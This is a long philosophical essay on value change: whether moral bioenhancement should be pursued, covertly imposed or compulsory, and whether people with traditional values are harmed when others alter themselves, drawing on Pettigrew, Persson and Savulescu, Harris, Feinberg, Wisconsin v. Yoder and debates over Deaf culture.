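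The method works better than checking that people want a change before it happens and are glad of it afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a man who rates becoming a parent 128 and remaining childless 120. If he became a parent, he would rate them 12 and 8. He would prefer parenthood both before and after, but he would value his life much less. If his present self has three quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 99 and childlessness 120, so the method favours remaining childless. A treatment that left Helen caring less about everything could likewise score lower than no treatment, even if she was glad of it.

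Helen's ratings before and after treatment also have to be on the same scale. If the treated Helen's 9 meant no more than a 7 did before, taking the treatment would score 5.5 instead of 6.9 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and she should decline. Pettigrew thinks people can match the scales by comparing differences. For example, Helen might judge that her opinion of the treated life had risen by the same amount that she used to rate living near her sister above living abroad. But she would have to remember accurately how strongly she used to feel, after a treatment that had removed one of her strongest feelings.

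### What could justify the weights

Pettigrew finds very few rational limits on how a person weights her past, present and future selves, and thinks the few that exist are closer to moral limits. A person should normally give every self some weight, because she is choosing for them all, but she can ignore a self whose values she finds morally abhorrent. She may owe more to a future self who has to live with most of the consequences. A past self who made sacrifices may also have a claim, as when a woman who practised music for years suddenly wants to study physics instead.

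A person may also give less weight to a self she feels little connection with, although she doesn't have to. Helen may owe her treated self more weight because that self might live with the result for forty years, but she may hardly recognise herself in a woman who doesn't mind infidelity. If her past selves worked hard to keep her marriage vow and would also have rated the treatment 2, giving them and her present self a little over 3/7 of the total weight is enough for her to decline.

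The method is also vulnerable to a version of Parfit's drug. Suppose the clinic added something that made the treated Helen rate her life 100. Even if her present self had 95 per cent of the weight, the treatment would score 6.9, against 6 for declining it. Helen could avoid this result by giving that later self almost no weight, but it would be odd if she had to care less about a future self the happier that self would be.

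A better reason would be that the clinic had created the enthusiasm. She could give full weight to a later self who had come to her values through experience and reflection, and much less to one whose approval was produced by the treatment. The weights would then depend on the tests of legitimate change. But Pettigrew uses his weighted scores to decide when a government may legitimately steer people into choices that will change their values. If the weights already depended on whether a change was legitimate, using the scores to settle that question would be circular.

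The present self also sets the weights, so the self who most fears the change decides how much that fear should count. Pettigrew accepts this because someone has to choose and the later selves can't do it yet. This is easiest to accept when Helen is choosing for herself. A husband, a doctor or an AI system choosing weights for her would need further justification. Her score also leaves out everyone else the treatment might affect.

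## Whether people should be altered to behave more morally

A treatment might be worth having if it made people treat others better, even if it did nothing for the people who took it. Philosophers use the term "moral enhancement" for an intervention meant to make someone's motives or conduct morally better. Hardly anyone objects to teaching children not to hit, so philosophers argue mostly about drugs, brain stimulation and genetic changes. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that humanity may need such treatments to survive.

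### The argument from danger

*The Duty to be Morally Enhanced* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) traces the limits of people's moral concern to evolution. For most of their history, human beings lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only what was near them. They came to care about relatives, people they met every day and anyone suffering in front of them, but not much about strangers or the distant future. Their sympathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, so a man who pities one starving child won't feel a hundred times as much pity for a hundred. People also feel responsible mainly for what they cause by themselves, which is why a commuter hardly feels responsible for climate change.

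Modern technology makes these limits dangerous. Persson and Savulescu think it is generally easier to do harm than good. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Better weapons widen the gap. Australian scientists accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed nearly all infected mice, and terrorists might be able to do something similar with smallpox.

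Persson and Savulescu accept that moral education has achieved something, but they think it works too slowly to keep pace with technology. They also think sympathy and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes could in principle strengthen them. They conclude that people ought to look for safe ways to do this and use any they find.

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. They were more cautious in the later version, accepting that people might misuse the treatments, that researchers may never find one that works, and that education and legal reform will be necessary anyway. But they still think it could be right to give moral enhancements to people without their consent, especially children.

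The British bioethicist John Harris attacks most of these premises. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he denies that doing harm is easier than doing good. In 2009, a passenger called Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man who was trying to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people, and probably saved them all within moments, and vaccines have saved far more people. Persson and Savulescu can answer that Schuringa had the chance only because someone else was about to kill those people, whereas a killer can choose when to act. That seems right, and their argument requires only the weaker claim that a few people can now do enormous harm.

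But the weaker claim raises a different problem for them. Suppose one person in ten million would release an engineered virus if they could. In a world of 8 billion, that is 800 people. A treatment that halved the number would leave 400, any one of whom would be enough to cause a disaster. To remove the danger, the treatment would have to work on almost everybody, including those least willing to take it. The treatment also wouldn't stop a careless laboratory worker, and Harris thinks accidents and stupidity may be at least as dangerous as malice. The argument is stronger for climate change, where a small increase in the average voter's concern for future people could make a difference.

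Harris also doubts that education is too slow. He says education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism in about a century. Persson and Savulescu reply that many people only say they believe in equality, and they point to the genocide in Rwanda. But they also say it may take decades to discover effective biomedical treatments, so the slowness of education is not much of a reason to prefer such treatments.

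In 2008 they had gone further and warned that, until moral enhancement caught up, making people cleverer would speed up dangerous science. Harris objects that holding back science would lead to deaths that better medicine could prevent. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that holding back science would hold back moral enhancement too.

### Serotonin and oxytocin

The premise about biology has the weakest support. Persson and Savulescu cite as evidence the claim that women are on average more altruistic than men, but upbringing could also explain the difference.

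In 2010 the psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on the brain chemical serotonin, and a placebo on another day. On citalopram, the volunteers were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, mainly when the killing was direct and vivid, such as pushing a man in front of a train. In a bargaining game, they were also less likely to reject an unfair offer, where rejecting it would have left the other player with nothing.

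Citalopram seems to have made people more reluctant to do harm, but whether that was a moral improvement depends on one's ethics. A utilitarian thinks it is right to save the larger number, even by killing, so by utilitarian standards the drug made people's judgements worse. Persson and Savulescu lean towards rejecting the traditional rules against such killing, so they may have to agree.

Crockett's group published another experiment in 2015, in which people could pay to prevent electric shocks. On placebo, they paid about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare a stranger. On the antidepressant citalopram, they paid about 60p and 73p. The drug raised both amounts, so it may have increased a general dislike of harm rather than concern for others. Both experiments used single doses, and antidepressants can act differently after weeks of use.

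Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once looked more promising. Kosfeld and colleagues (2005) reported that 45 per cent of men who inhaled it trusted a stranger with all the money they could hand over, compared with 21 per cent of men on placebo. But that experiment included only 58 men. When Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated it with 677 people, they found no overall effect on trust. A Belgian laboratory also failed to reproduce its own striking result with oxytocin.

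Persson and Savulescu report that, even in the favourable studies, people given oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own. They conclude that people would need moral reasoning to extend any extra sympathy to outsiders. The samples in this research were small, which is a reason to doubt this finding as well as the favourable ones. Dubljević and Racine reviewed seven proposed methods of moral enhancement in 2017, including both of these drugs, and judged that none worked well enough to use.

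### Weakening one bad motive

The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement* (2008), counts a change as a moral enhancement if a person can reasonably expect it to give her better motives overall than she would otherwise have had. He imagines a man called Smith, who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill that weakens a particular emotion. The pill has no side effects, and Smith chooses it freely and for good reasons. Douglas argues that Smith may take the pill, but not that he or anyone else must.

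People disagree about what makes a motive good, so Douglas looks for emotions that almost any moral theory would count as a hindrance. His examples of these "counter-moral emotions" are a strong aversion to a racial group and the impulse to violence. Racial aversion can stop a person from feeling sympathy for someone and can bias the person's reasoning, so weakening it should appeal both to people who think morality depends on sympathy and to people who think it depends on reason. *A Kantian ethics approach to moral bioenhancement* agrees that weakening it should appeal to followers of Immanuel Kant, who put reasoning at the centre of morality.

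The American philosopher Michael Sandel objects to enhancement in general because he thinks it shows too little acceptance of what life has given us. Douglas replies that Smith's racism is the sort of thing Smith shouldn't accept.

Harris objects that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which education can correct. That is often true, but a manager may sincerely believe that all races are equal and still feel an unease that further argument can't remove when a black applicant walks in. Harris also worries that a drug might weaken valuable aversions, such as a mother's anger at someone who tortured her child, along with the bad ones. Douglas himself says that impulsive aggression may be just what is needed from someone who sees an attack in the street. A pill that made Smith gentle with his family might leave him unable to help the victim of such an attack.

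Improving one person's motives can also lead others to exploit that person. In Douglas's example, two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catches. Jim is selfish and knows Jack's character. If Jack is going to cheat, Jim gets a benefit of 5 by keeping to the limit and only 1 by cheating as well, because the fish would run out, so he keeps to it. If a pill has made Jack honest, Jim gets 10 by keeping to the limit and 11 by cheating, so he cheats. With slightly different numbers, Jack's honesty would lead Jim to keep to the limit too. Douglas doubts that enhancing people like Smith would increase cheating overall.

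### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. He argues that there is no virtue in doing what one has to do, and quotes God's description of humanity in Milton's *Paradise Lost*: "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall."

Persson and Savulescu reply that stronger sympathy wouldn't force anyone to be good. If people can be free even though their choices have causes, a man whose sympathy comes partly from a drug is as free as one who was born kind. If freedom requires choices that nothing fully causes, no drug can fully control those choices. The second argument is incomplete, since a drug could still leave a man with very little chance of choosing badly.

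Douglas gives a better answer in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. A drug that gave someone an overpowering urge to donate to charity might reduce his freedom, but a drug that weakened a bias or a temptation wouldn't obviously reduce it. A jealous wife who hates her jealousy would probably feel freer without it.

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, consider the objection that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom. They imagine a computer, the God Machine, that monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind without their noticing. It doesn't intervene in petty theft or tax evasion. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they say the God Machine wouldn't be a moral enhancement, because it would block bad decisions without improving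 anyone's motives. They still defend it, because they think preventing a child's torture matters more than the torturer's freedom.

They also argue, following Frankfurt, that most people would be as responsible for their good conduct as they are now. A woman who decides for her own reasons to keep a promise deserves credit for it, even if a hidden mechanism would have stopped her from deciding to break it, because the mechanism played no part in her decision.

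Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. If officials secretly cancel your passport and you never travel, you have still lost the freedom to do so. He also imagines that the God Machine swaps a dying patient's hoarded painkillers for sugar pills. She dies naturally without taking them, but she was wrong to believe that she could end her life when she chose.

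These cases show that the God Machine would take away a freedom, but not that the freedom is worth having. It is harder to see much value in the freedom to commit torture than in the freedom to travel. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, makes the related point that Harris still has to explain why the freedom to do wrong matters more than people doing right.

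Robert Sparrow's objection in *Better living through chemistry* is more convincing. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom freedom means that nobody else has you in their power, so a slave whose kind master never interferes is still a slave. People under the God Machine would be in much the same position, even if it never interfered with them. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine blocks. But they would have the machine stop the assembly from ever permitting acts like torture, so on those acts the assembly could not overrule whoever wrote the original list. Sparrow objects to one party controlling another, so his objection doesn't apply to Smith, who takes his own pill.

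### Enhancement in secret

The philosopher Parker Crutchfield argues in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2018) that if a government made everyone take a moral enhancement, it should do so secretly. He reasons that a compulsory programme would be a public health measure, so we should judge it by the values of public health, which include benefit, equality, liberty and autonomy. He thinks a secret programme would serve these values better than an open one. For example, the government would not need to catch and punish people who refused the drug, because nobody would know they were taking it.

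That argument is only that enhancement should be secret if it is compulsory. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, Crutchfield (2021) goes on to argue that it should be both compulsory and secret.

In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, Alexander Zambrano doubts that the rules of public health apply here and argues that concern for autonomy favours an open programme. Crutchfield rejects both criticisms in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019), but Zambrano seems to have the better case on autonomy. People who know about a programme can protest, tell a doctor about side effects or vote the government out, while those who don't know are like Joan, whose husband put the drug in her coffee. If the secret came out, they might also stop trusting vaccines and tap water. Anyone who finds secret dosing outrageous can accept Crutchfield's first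 argument and conclude that enhancement shouldn't be compulsory.

### Editing out psychopathy

Dearnaley expects technology to make human wants much easier to change, and considers using it to remove psychopathy from future generations. He supposes that 2 to 4 per cent of people are psychopaths, who feel little empathy or remorse, and that the cause is mostly genetic. If so, doctors could edit the genes of children at risk, at birth or earlier. Many psychopaths regard their lack of conscience as an advantage and might refuse, but most other people fear them. Dearnaley expects that a society guided by superintelligent AI would end psychopathy within a few generations. He thinks he agrees with this, although it makes him squeamish.

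His figure for the prevalence of psychopathy looks high. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of the general population and found a prevalence of 4.5 per cent across all measures, but only 1.2 per cent in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. Psychopathy also seems to be a matter of degree, so someone would have to choose a cut-off, and once the most callous 1 per cent were gone, the next most callous would become the extreme.

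Calling psychopathic traits "mostly genetic" is also too strong, since twin studies attribute roughly half the variation in them to genes. Researchers can't yet say which genes are involved. In a study of antisocial behaviour in about 85,000 people, Tielbeek and colleagues (2022) found that common genetic variants accounted for only about 8 per cent of the variation. Upbringing can help too. Hyde and colleagues (2016) found that adopted toddlers were more callous if their birth mothers had been antisocial, but this link was weaker when their adoptive mothers gave them plenty of praise and encouragement.

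Even if the editing worked, it would change what an AI system learns about human values by studying people. If 97 people in 100 want strict rules against manipulating others and 3 want to be free to manipulate, the system would find 97 per cent support for the rules before the editing and 100 per cent after it, although nobody has changed their mind. The system would no longer count the minority's outlook among human values, and the unanimity would not show whether removing that outlook was right.

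Most people's dislike of the psychopathic outlook isn't enough to justify editing it out. Adults' religiousness is also partly heritable, so if dislike were enough, a society could edit out devotion or doubt, whichever most of its members disliked. The case for editing out psychopathy has to rest on the harm psychopaths do to others, and it is weaker for people with psychopathic traits who never do serious harm.

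### Taking the hatred out of war

In his other proposal, Dearnaley imagines genetically removing the capacity to see enemies as less than human, which would change nearly everyone. People at war often come to see their enemies this way, which makes it easier to kill them. If only some countries made this change, they would be in danger, because their soldiers would hesitate to kill while the enemy's would not.

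Some invented scores show the problem. Two altered countries live in peace and get 5 each, while two unaltered countries fight costly wars and get 2 each. When an unaltered country meets an altered one, it conquers it and gets 7, and the altered country gets 0. If p is the share of countries that are altered, and any two are equally likely to meet, the average scores are:

altered: 5p

unaltered: 7p + 2(1 − p) = 5p + 2

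A country does better by 2 if it stays unaltered, no matter how many others have changed, so each country has a reason to stay as it is or to change back.

Dearnaley's solution is to keep the capacity but make it conditional. People could dehumanise a group only after clear evidence that the group had dehumanised them first, or had been the first to do it to somebody else. Two countries with this version would still have peace. Against an unaltered enemy, they would only be a little slow to start fighting, so suppose they got 1.5 and the enemy 2.5:

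conditional: 5p + 1.5(1 − p)

unaltered: 2.5p + 2(1 − p)

Now the altered countries do better once they make up more than a sixth of the total. The first few would still lose slightly, so several would need to change together.

The weak point is the evidence that sets off the hatred. Governments that want a war already accuse the enemy of atrocities, sometimes falsely. In 1990 a Kuwaiti girl told members of the US Congress that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die. She turned out to be the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador, and investigators found no good evidence for her story. Dearnaley allows for disinformation, but if it succeeded even once, the hatred could spread. If country A wrongly came to hate country B, B and everyone else would then have real evidence against A.

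The change might also prevent less violence than he hopes. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) found that dehumanising people made participants more willing to harm them for gain, but not more willing to harm them as deserved punishment. A soldier who thinks his enemies are wicked human beings may therefore kill them as readily as one who thinks they are less than human.

### Empathy, self-control and loyalty

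People may not agree on what would count as an improvement. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports no consensus even on which mental processes make up our moral psychology. The philosopher David DeGrazia (2014) argued that people with different reasonable moral outlooks still agree that traits such as sadism, weak will and a serious lack of empathy are bad. That seems true of serious deficiencies, but people might still disagree about giving everyone else more of the corresponding virtues.

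Empathy can conflict with fairness. Batson and colleagues (1995) told people about a sick girl on a waiting list for treatment and let them move her ahead of other children who had waited longer or needed it more. About three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with a third of those asked to stay objective. More empathy might therefore make a cold father behave better but make a judge less fair. Douglas makes a similar point about someone already overwhelmed by sympathy.

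Self-control is easier to agree on, because a monk and a utilitarian both need it to live as they think they should. The evidence that a drug can help is also better. Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedes with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and found that men's crime rate was about a third lower while they were taking medication. The study compared the same people at different times, but they may have taken the drugs when their lives were calmer anyway. Self-control also helps people carry out bad plans, so making a terrorist less impulsive could make him more dangerous.

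People disagree most about loyalty. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) found that American conservatives gave it more weight in moral judgements than liberals did. Persson and Savulescu want people to care more about strangers, but if a treatment that achieved this also made people care less about their own families, many would think it had made them worse. Harris, who is not a traditionalist, also worries about weakening family ties. A drug that increased loyalty might please those who put family first, but it could also make people more willing to cover up a brother's crime. Both sides could probably accept a treatment for a man who felt no loyalty to anyone, including his own children, but they would disagree about how much loyalty to give him.

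## Whether people with traditional values are harmed when others are altered

Disagreements about loyalty and jealousy matter more because one person's choice can affect others. Helen, the wife who would rather keep her jealousy, could decline the treatment, but her life might still change if half her town accepted it. Her daughter might want it, employers might prefer people who have had it, and the congregation where she and her husband renew their vows each year might run short of members. Helen may feel that she has lost a great deal even though she never had the treatment, but whether it has harmed her depends partly on what "harm" means.

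### Two definitions of harm

On the comparative definition, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, even if nobody did anything wrong. In this sense, an earthquake can harm Helen, a baker, and so can the opening of a better bakery across the road.

How often this kind of harm happens depends on what well-being is. If only experiences matter, a failed hope can't harm someone who never learns that it failed. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* attributes that view to classical utilitarians and contrasts it with the view of the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought such a person could be harmed.

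The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg wanted a definition of harm that lawmakers could use. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he defined it as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. An interest is anything a person has a stake in, such as her health, her income or a project she has worked on for years. The setback is wrongful if it violates her rights. In an earlier essay, he pointed out that bad luck can block an interest but only people can invade one, so an earthquake causes harm in the ordinary sense but not in the usual legal sense. The better baker sets back Helen's interests without violating her rights, so on Feinberg's definition he doesn't harm her either.

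The choice of definition matters because many liberals accept John Stuart Mill's harm principle, on which the state may coerce someone only to prevent harm to others. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, points out that if any bad effect on another person counts as harm, the principle won't do enough to protect liberty. Feinberg's definition avoids that problem, but only by relying on a prior account of people's rights. If Helen claims a right to live among people who can feel jealousy, the definition can't tell us whether she has one. (Philosophers are still looking for ways to limit what the principle covers, including McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025), in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*.)

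### Treatment without consent, and distress

Suppose Helen's husband secretly gives her the drug, as Joan's husband did. That is harm on Feinberg's definition, because it violates her right to decide what happens to her mind and defeats her plan to live by her vow. On the comparative definition, it might not be. If the treated Helen is happier and gets more of what she then wants, a hedonist would have to say that her husband did her a favour, and so would a simple desire theorist. Almost nobody would accept that as a defence, which suggests that the comparative definition leaves out something important. (Consent that someone gives under pressure from family or an employer is harder to judge, as it was for Avi.)

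On the comparative definition, distress about other people's treatment can count as harm. Suppose nobody treats Helen, but she lies awake thinking about what goes on in treated households. She is worse off than if the clinic had never opened, so the clinic has harmed her. The Victorian Web makes the same point about a religious person who takes offence at what others do in private.

By Feinberg's definition, the neighbours haven't harmed Helen, because they haven't violated her rights. *Joel Feinberg and the justification of hard paternalism* explains that he thought only wrongful harm and wrongful offence to others were good reasons for criminal laws. He didn't think offence was wrongful if it came merely from knowing about other people's private conduct.

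In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued against banning conduct merely because the thought of it distresses other people. If such distress were enough to justify a ban, people would be free to do only what nobody seriously minded. Distress is also an awkward basis for Helen's complaint, because the clinic could offer to treat it. Treatment would relieve her distress, but it would not change what had happened to marriage in her town, which was what she objected to.

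### Losing to altered rivals

Altered people might also outcompete those who refuse to be altered. Suppose a drug made people love working at weekends (no existing drug does), and five accountants are competing for a promotion worth 10 to each of them. If nobody takes the drug, each has one chance in five, worth 2. Someone who takes it alone is sure to win and ends up with 9, after subtracting 1 for his lost weekends. If all five take it, each again has one chance in five but has lost his weekends, so he ends up with 1. Anyone who refuses while others take it gets nothing. Each therefore has a reason to take the drug whatever the others do, although all five would be better off if nobody took it.

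Suppose that one of the five, David, keeps the Jewish Sabbath, and working through it would be a loss of 5 to him. If the other four take the drug, he does better to refuse, because by joining them he would lose 5 for a one-in-five chance worth only 2. But refusing leaves him no chance of the promotion, when he would have had one chance in five if nobody had taken the drug. On the comparative definition, his colleagues have harmed him. On Feinberg's they haven't, because he had no right to the promotion and they didn't cheat. Mill took a similar view in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's loss, but that society should interfere only if the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

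A government could stop the race by closing every office at the weekend, but rules like that can burden other traditions. In *Braunfeld v. Brown* (1961), Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers in Philadelphia complained that a Sunday-closing law made them lose a second day's trade each week, because their religion already required them to close on Saturdays. The US Supreme Court upheld the law. A narrower remedy is to make employers accommodate people like David. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), which involved a postal worker who wouldn't deliver on Sundays, the same court ruled that employers must do this unless it would substantially raise their costs. That would let David keep his Saturdays free, but he still might not be promoted.

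### Children and *Wisconsin v. Yoder*

Traditions also need new members, most of whom are children. If an official had Helen's young daughter treated without asking anyone, he would wrong the girl and probably Helen as well, since parents have some claim to decide how their children grow up. If the daughter chose the treatment at thirty, Helen might lose just as much, but nobody would have wronged her.

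Teenagers fall between these cases. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered three Amish fathers' refusal to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to high school. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but the fathers believed high school would endanger their children's salvation and their own. A county court had fined each father $5.

John Hostetler, an expert on the Amish, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Old Order Amish community in the United States. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It found that one or two more years of school would do little for children who were already learning to farm and keep house, and would take them from their community at the age when they needed to grow into its faith.

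The Amish had a good complaint under both definitions, since the law threatened to make them worse off and, as the court saw it, violated their right to practise their religion. But the threat came from a state using criminal law against parents. The Amish weren't asking Wisconsin to keep other people's children out of high school. The ruling would help Helen if the government ordered her to have her daughter treated, but it gives her no way to stop her neighbours from treating themselves.

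It might not help her at all if her reasons were secular. The court wrote that someone like Henry Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond on philosophical grounds, would have had no such claim. (The court relied on *Yoder* again in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), when it sided with religious parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters.)

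Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because he thought the court had treated the case as a dispute between parents and the state and overlooked the children. He agreed with the ruling on Frieda Yoder's father because Frieda had testified that she left school because of her own religious beliefs, but nobody had asked the other two children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, about theirs. Douglas wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear from them before exempting their fathers, because a child who hoped to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with the Amish tradition. The majority answered that the children weren't parties to the case and that nothing suggested they disagreed with their parents.

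Douglas seems right that the parents' loss can't decide the question by itself. The majority wrote that there was no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, but Justice Byron White, who voted with the majority, pointed to testimony that many young people left. Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30 per cent. If a boy was going to leave anyway, missing high school would harm his interests for the sake of his parents'.

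His argument would also count against parents who used technology to make a child permanently devout. If they had her doubts removed, she might be unable to change her mind at twenty, whereas a girl whose parents only kept her out of school still could.

### A congregation of twenty

Adult members can leave too. Suppose Helen's congregation has 20 members and needs at least 12 to pay its minister and heat the building. (Some real communities have fixed minimums, such as the ten men Orthodox Jews need present to say certain prayers.) Nine members have the treatment, find that the yearly renewal of vows no longer means much to them, and stop coming. The other 11 have to close the church. Each of the nine chose freely, and no single departure would have closed the church by itself.

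On the comparative definition, each of the nine nevertheless harmed the 11, because if any one of the nine had stayed, there would have been 12. Now suppose a tenth member also leaves. If any one of the ten had stayed, there would have been 11, which is still too few. No single departure made a difference, so on this definition none of the ten harmed anyone. It is absurd that a tenth departure should mean the first nine harmed no one.

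Parfit suggested that several acts can together harm someone even if none of them does so alone. On that view, the ten together harmed the remaining members. Philosophers dispute whether this idea works in general, but without something like it, the comparative definition can't explain who harmed Helen.

On Feinberg's definition, the people who left harmed nobody unless they broke a promise, such as one to share the mortgage. People are entitled to leave a church, and few would deny this if these members had moved to another town or read a book that changed their minds. Nor do their departures add up to a wrong, because Helen has no claim to other people's company on Sundays. A hundred households that each tip a little waste into a river do together wrong the people downstream, who have a claim to clean water.

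### Cochlear implants and the Deaf community

Deaf people have faced a real version of this problem. A cochlear implant, which is placed surgically, stimulates the auditory nerve and gives a deaf person some hearing. Many deaf people who use a sign language see themselves as members of a cultural minority, which they call Deaf with a capital D, rather than as disabled. In the 1980s and early 1990s, they protested against giving implants to young children, and some critics compared the search for a cure to genocide.

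Robert Sparrow, who also objected to the God Machine, partly takes their side. In *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005), he explains that about 90 per cent of deaf children have hearing parents, so they learn Deaf culture mainly from schools and clubs rather than their families. He imagines an implant that gives perfect hearing. If all the hearing parents chose it and all the Deaf parents refused it, nine in ten potential members would grow up outside the culture. The community would then have less to offer. Eventually even Deaf parents would begin to choose the implant for their children, and the culture would die out although no parent had wanted that.

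Sparrow accepts that hearing parents may use such an implant once it exists, but he objects to governments paying for the research. He thinks a government should stay as neutral as it can between its citizens' cultures, and that it can't claim to be neutral while funding a device likely to destroy one of them. He also argues that Deaf people have an interest in their culture's survival because many of their long-term projects depend on it. In Feinberg's terms, the end of the culture would set back that interest, and the government's failure to respect its Deaf citizens would make the setback wrongful.

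Levy (2007), in *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?*, disagrees. A deaf child who joins the Deaf community usually leaves her parents' culture, and Levy thinks parents have a stronger claim than anyone else to decide which culture their child belongs to. He thinks even Deaf parents' claim has limits, because a child has a right to a future with a wide range of valuable choices, and Deaf people do badly on various social and economic measures. If Deaf culture died out, he would find it sad but not tragic, because the children who might have joined it would have more opportunities elsewhere.

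Sparrow would say that much of this disadvantage comes from how hearing people have arranged society, and that it would shrink if everyone learned to sign. Levy's point about parents is still strong, since a community's need for members doesn't give it a claim to any particular child. But his point is about children, and adults have the most to lose. A Deaf woman of fifty could lose her club, her theatre and most of the people she can talk to easily. She would take little comfort from the wider choices open to children she will never meet. On the comparative definition, a perfect implant would harm her even if everyone who used it had a right to do so.

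A culture might also disappear without anyone being worse off. Sparrow, in *Implants and ethnocide*, borrows the Babel fish from Douglas Adams's novels, a creature that sits in the ear and translates every language. If a government gave one to every child in a small linguistic minority, the children would have better prospects, but their language might be dying out within two generations. Anyone who objects to that loss even if it harms no one must think the culture has value in some other way, which is a separate question from whether its members are harmed.

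Parents have largely settled the dispute over implants by choosing them. The US National Association of the Deaf dropped its strongest criticisms in 2000, and Sparrow writes that Deaf institutions had to choose between welcoming children with implants and becoming irrelevant to them. In April 2026, American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited form of deafness, and Live Science's *'A landmark moment for the field'* reports that 16 of the 20 people in a trial could hear better within six months. This form of deafness affects only about 50 American newborns a year, so the therapy is a small threat to Deaf culture unless similar ones follow.

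Most of the dispute with the Deaf critics was about children who were too young to choose, whereas the people who left Helen's congregation were adults making decisions about their own minds. Her case for stopping them is therefore weaker than the critics' case.

### The hope that a way of life will continue

Helen might make a broader complaint, which covers more than her own congregation and doesn't accuse anyone of behaving badly:

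1. A person's life goes worse when her central desires fail.
2. One of Helen's central desires is that her way of life should continue.
3. If enough other people freely have the treatment, it will end.
4. So their choices make her life go worse, and on the comparative definition they harm her.

The third step is uncertain. The Amish have grown from fewer than 100,000 at the time of *Yoder* to about 400,000 now, although almost everyone around them has cars and television. But the Amish have large families and their own schools, which many traditions lack.

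Parfit gave a reason to doubt the first step. Suppose you meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. You feel for her and strongly want her to recover. You never hear of her again, but years later she is cured. Her cure doesn't seem to make your life go better. If it doesn't, her death wouldn't have made your life go worse. Parfit therefore considered a narrower theory, which counts only people's desires about their own lives.

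On that theory, Helen's hope that couples in distant cities will stay capable of jealousy is like your hope for the stranger. Her hope for her congregation is different. She has sung there for thirty years, taught its children and helped to pay for the roof. She renews her vows together with these people, much as a violinist plays a quartet with three others, so the practice is part of her own life.

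Another of Parfit's examples supports her. A father tries to give his children a good start, then goes into exile and never learns that their lives have gone badly, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. He wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't, so his own life has gone worse in a way that mattered to him.

The argument therefore seems to work for practices that a believer has helped to build or pass on, but not for the morals of people she has nothing to do with. Even where it shows that she is harmed, it may not give her a claim on anyone else. If a man's central desire is to marry a particular woman and she refuses him, the same reasoning implies that she has made his life go worse. That is probably true, but it gives him no claim on her.

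### Preferences about other people's lives

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that governments should ignore some desires even when they are trying to satisfy as many as possible. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished personal preferences, about what someone will have or do herself, from external preferences, about how other people live or what they receive. In one of his examples, some citizens who don't swim want their town to build a pool because they approve of sport. If the town counts their wishes, the swimmers benefit from other people's approval as well as from their own preferences. Dworkin called this a form of double counting and thought it denied people equal treatment.

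Suppose a town of 100 people has to decide whether to allow the jealousy clinic. Thirty want the treatment, 50 want nobody to have it, and 20 don't mind. If every preference counts, the clinic loses by 50 to 30. But if the 50 people's objections are purely external, Dworkin's view is that the town shouldn't count them. The clinic then wins by 30 to 0, and the 50 don't have to use it.

Hart objected in 1979 that such cases involve no double counting, because each citizen's preference counts once. He seems right about that. But Dworkin's deeper worry, that people whose way of life the majority despises would lose every time, doesn't depend on double counting.

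Helen's preferences are harder to sort than the non-swimmers'. Her wish to sing in a choir is personal, but she can't satisfy it unless other people want to sing too. Dworkin discussed a similar mixture, in which a white law student prefers white classmates for his own comfort, but only because he looks down on black people. Dworkin thought that a preference with such a source shouldn't count either. Helen's wish for company in her faith needn't involve contempt for anyone, so it would be unfair to treat it like the student's. For example, a town could count it as a reason to give her congregation a cheap hall, but not as a reason to keep other people jealous.

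Dworkin's objection is also about how governments should make decisions, not about what is good for Helen. A town could be right to ignore her hopes for her neighbours even if doing so makes her life worse.

### Devlin, Hart and shared morality

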